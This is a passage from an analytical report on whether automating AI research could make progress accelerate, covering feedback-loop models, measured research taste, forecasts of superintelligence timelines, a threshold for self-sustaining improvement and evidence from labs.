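The estimates are informed guesses from five people. Forethought found them through its own contacts and thinks they expect faster progress than most. The estimates also predate TasteVal, where the best model had a compute multiplier of 2.3, which casts doubt on the idea that competent people already choose experiments almost perfectly.

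### When progress feeds on itself

A one-time speed-up is different from progress that keeps getting faster. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examined whether progress could keep getting faster in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define a software intelligence explosion as progress that accelerates through better software alone, with a fixed stock of hardware.

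Their argument starts from a feedback loop. When AI systems do the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then look for the next improvement. But improvements get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the return is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

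Davidson and Eth estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown, so the return is probably above 1 by their measure.

With compute fixed, however, a lab that doubles its AI researchers may not double its research effort. In the Cobb–Douglas example, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only 1.32, so the return would have to exceed 2.5 for progress to accelerate. If labour substitutes poorly for compute, extra labour adds less and less, and this loop eventually stops accelerating progress whatever the return is.

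Davidson and Eth recognise that fixed compute limits the number of experiments and that training each new generation of AI could take months. But they think there are plausible ways round both obstacles, because better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given score, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that score.

Whether this works depends on how large an experiment needs to be. If a test on a model as capable as last year's is still informative, better methods let the lab run more and more tests. If an informative test always needs, say, a hundredth of the compute of the largest model, the number of tests never rises. That is why Whitfill and Wu got opposite results after allowing for frontier-scale experiments. Zhao and colleagues' audit suggests an answer in between, where a lab can screen ideas with little compute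 but still needs large tests to choose among those that pass.

### Could taste alone be enough?

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that improving research taste could drive runaway progress even if the number of AI researchers did not grow. The best human researchers seem to have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, though their brains, genes and experience differ very little. If such small differences matter so much, human taste is probably far from its limit, and AI systems could go well beyond it. In the extreme case, a researcher could infer the next design from experiments that others have already run.

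Suppose that AI researchers then use better methods to improve their own taste. Let $S$ be software efficiency, and suppose that compute is the bottleneck, so that research output is proportional to taste $T$. Suppose also that taste rises with software as $T \propto S^{m}$, and that further improvements get harder as $S^{\beta}$. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } S \;\propto\; \frac{T}{S^{\beta}} \;\propto\; S^{\,m-\beta}$$

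Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than β. With β = 1 and $m$ = 1.3, each doubling of software takes 81% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, all later ones together take less than three years, so in practice progress would keep accelerating until it met some physical limit. Forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. With $m$ = 0.7 and the same β, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

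The condition is about how fast AI systems can improve, so the observation about human researchers is weak evidence for it. Even if human taste is far from its limit, AI systems might still improve slowly. Researchers' track records may also exaggerate differences in taste. If the value of ideas follows a power law, luck alone will make some careers many times more successful than others.

A reply published with the argument proposes a more concrete route: training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which is more practice than people can get. Wen, Si and colleagues' trained model shows that this can work to some extent, and a lab that logs all its experiments already has the data. But forecasts of experimental results have improved only slowly so far.

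In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open language models, rejects the picture of runaway progress. He expects AI systems to do "rapid cycles of trial and error" on narrow signals such as the loss. He grants that this improves models but thinks the important steps come from messier work, in which people study the data, build intuitions and start large runs on a hunch. His example is a small dataset meant to teach the Tülu 3 models to follow instructions, which unexpectedly improved their mathematics. Lambert calls this a lucky find rather than a result anyone could have reached by steadily improving a metric.

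A simple calculation from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* supports part of this view. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI agents can improve only the one with a clear score. Even if they reduce that process's compute to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress speeds up for a while and then returns to the pace of the process that agents can't improve. That process might be developing research ideas, since the agents in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering well but gave up on their ideas too soon.

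Lambert also wrote that AI capabilities in the areas people measure were continuing to improve at the same rate, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven mostly by reasoning models. The Tülu example can also support the other side, because a lucky find of this kind requires trying a dataset and then checking scores it wasn't meant to affect, which agents could do thousands of times.

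### Putting measured taste into a forecast

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation that predicts when AI will reach milestones such as full automation of coding and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). After coding is fully automated, the speed of progress in the model depends heavily on how fast research taste improves as AI systems become more capable. Until recently, forecasters had to set that rate by judgment.

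Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the judgment with their measurement. They expressed the trend in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had assumed about 8 points per doubling. With all of Kokotajlo's other values unchanged, 10,000 simulations gave these results:

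| Result | Kokotajlo's value | TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The 95% interval for their measurement runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original 8. The data therefore favour faster improvement without ruling out the slower rate. Kokotajlo and two colleagues also supported the design of TasteVal, so the test and the forecasting model aren't fully independent.

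Other inputs to the model matter at least as much. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR objects that a single number, which controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters also revise their own estimates. In April, Kokotajlo moved the median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. A year-and-a-half difference in the superintelligence forecast is therefore about the size of an ordinary revision.

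### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, avoids predicting dates. It asks whether AI systems are already good enough to keep accelerating their own progress with no growth in people or compute. That happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

$$\frac{\text{growth of efficiency}}{\text{growth of research effort}} \times \frac{\text{extra research effort}}{\text{per index point}} \times \frac{\text{index points}}{\text{per unit of efficiency}} > 1$$

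The first factor is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. The last factor is about 6.5, because multiplying training compute by $e$ (about 2.7) raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better methods have the same effect as more compute. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

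Nobody has measured the middle factor directly, so the economists used a survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

per point, well below the threshold. To reach it, the engineers would have needed to become about 12 times as productive over the same period.

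The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of only about twofold, and METR notes that both reports call for a great deal of caution. The calculation also treats a gain in engineers' productivity as a gain in all research effort. In both formulas above, four times as much labour with fixed compute gives only 1.6 or 1.7 times as much research. That would put the middle factor at about 0.03.

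But the threshold may also be too high. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and research effort has still only tripled a year, the return to research is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to 0.094. That is almost the same as the survey-based estimate. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

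Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn added it. A doubling every 4.6 points means that each point makes experiment compute about $\ln 2/4.6$ = 0.151 more productive. In a lab with no spending on people, the condition becomes

$$0.151\, s_E + \gamma\, s_K > 0.154$$

where $s_E$ is the share of research spending on experiments, $s_K$ is the share spent on running AI researchers, and γ is how much better each unit of that spending gets per index point. The economists put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, progress sustains itself for almost any split of spending if γ is above about 0.21, which covers most of that range.

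The equation also tests the argument that taste alone is enough. If the lab spent everything on experiments, the measured trend would put the left side at 0.151, just short of the threshold, but the uncertainty in the trend allows anything from half the threshold to about one and a half times it.

The result changes if people still do part of the work. With a third of research spending on people, progress sustains itself only if γ is in the upper half of its range, and never if experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Labs have recently spent more than that on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and another that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model.

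| Calculation | What it assumes | Why that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model with TasteVal's trend | The trend since December 2025 continues | It covers less than a year |
| | Taste grows as fast in frontier labs as on one chip with a quick score | Frontier experiments are larger, run in parallel and take longer to judge |
| | Skill at choosing problems improves equally fast | Nobody has measured it |
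| | Kokotajlo's other values are right | The results are sensitive to several of them |
| Threshold of 0.154 | Efficiency and research effort both triple each year | Newer estimates of efficiency are higher, and effort may be too |
| | Better methods work like more compute at every scale | Gundlach and colleagues found large gains that depend on scale |
| | People, AI researchers and experiments combine into one kind of effort | AI systems may help with some research and not with the rest |
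| Estimate of 0.09 | Engineers' reports reflect total research effort | People may overrate the help, and experiments still take time |
| Threshold with taste added | The economists' measure of AI quality leaves taste out | Adding taste could count the same improvement twice |
| | AI directs all experiments and no money goes to people | No lab has reached this point |

### What laboratories have measured

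Labs have also published direct evidence that progress is speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, used figures from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) to calculate that pretraining loss has fallen seven times faster since early 2026. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI also said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

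A ratio of seven is large, but it depends on how slow the earlier years were as well as how fast the latest one was. For part of the earlier period, OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. If the company then returned its attention and compute to pretraining, the loss would have fallen faster even if no one had become better at research.

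The timing makes AI research taste an unlikely cause of the initial speed-up. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a compute multiplier of only 0.28 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test. Judging by the trend since then, models caught up with the best experts around mid-2026. A lab that let AI systems choose its experiments in January would probably have ended up with worse choices, unless its unreleased models were much better than the public ones. Coding agents were already useful by then, so AI more plausibly contributed by speeding up engineering.

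In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Because Claude led so little of the work in February, its leadership can't explain much of any acceleration that began around then, at least at Anthropic.

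The figure also gives a rough ceiling on the speed-up from tasks that AI can fully take over. If AI could do 26% of research tasks and nothing else, the limit from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* with σ = 0.5 would be a 1.8-fold increase in capacity. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Still, 26% is far below the 97% needed for a 900-fold increase in labour.

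One measurement does concern judgment. According to Anthropic figures reported by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made a better research decision than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This fits TasteVal's finding that models recently overtook experts. But a better decision in a comparison speeds up a lab only if somebody acts on it, and the figure doesn't show how often that happened.

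Neither the loss nor the share of work that Claude leads can show which kind of research caused a speed-up. The loss would fall in the same way whether a lab tried ten times as many changes or picked changes that were ten times as likely to work. An AI system can lead a project by tuning settings at random or by working from a theory. To tell these apart, a lab would need records of its experiments, including the failures:

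| Source of the speed-up | What the lab's records should show |
|---|---|
| More trial and error | More experiments, with no less compute per successful change |
| Faster engineering | Less time between an idea and its result, and fewer runs lost to bugs |
| Better taste | A higher hit rate and less compute per successful change |
| Better understanding | Accurate predictions written down before the runs, and fewer runs needed |

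Even these records could be misleading, because the hit rate falls as researchers use up the easy gains. A lab whose taste was improving might therefore see a constant hit rate. To avoid this problem, a lab could compare different ways of choosing experiments at the same time. It could collect a list of proposed experiments and randomly divide its compute among those chosen by experts, by an AI system, and by lottery. The difference in hit rate between each of the first two groups and the third would measure how much judgment helps.

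A similar experiment could estimate how well labour substitutes for compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. It would be better to ask about a tenfold increase, because the two formulas predict the same gain from twice the labour to within about 1%, but predict gains of 2.5-fold and 1.8-fold from ten times the labour.
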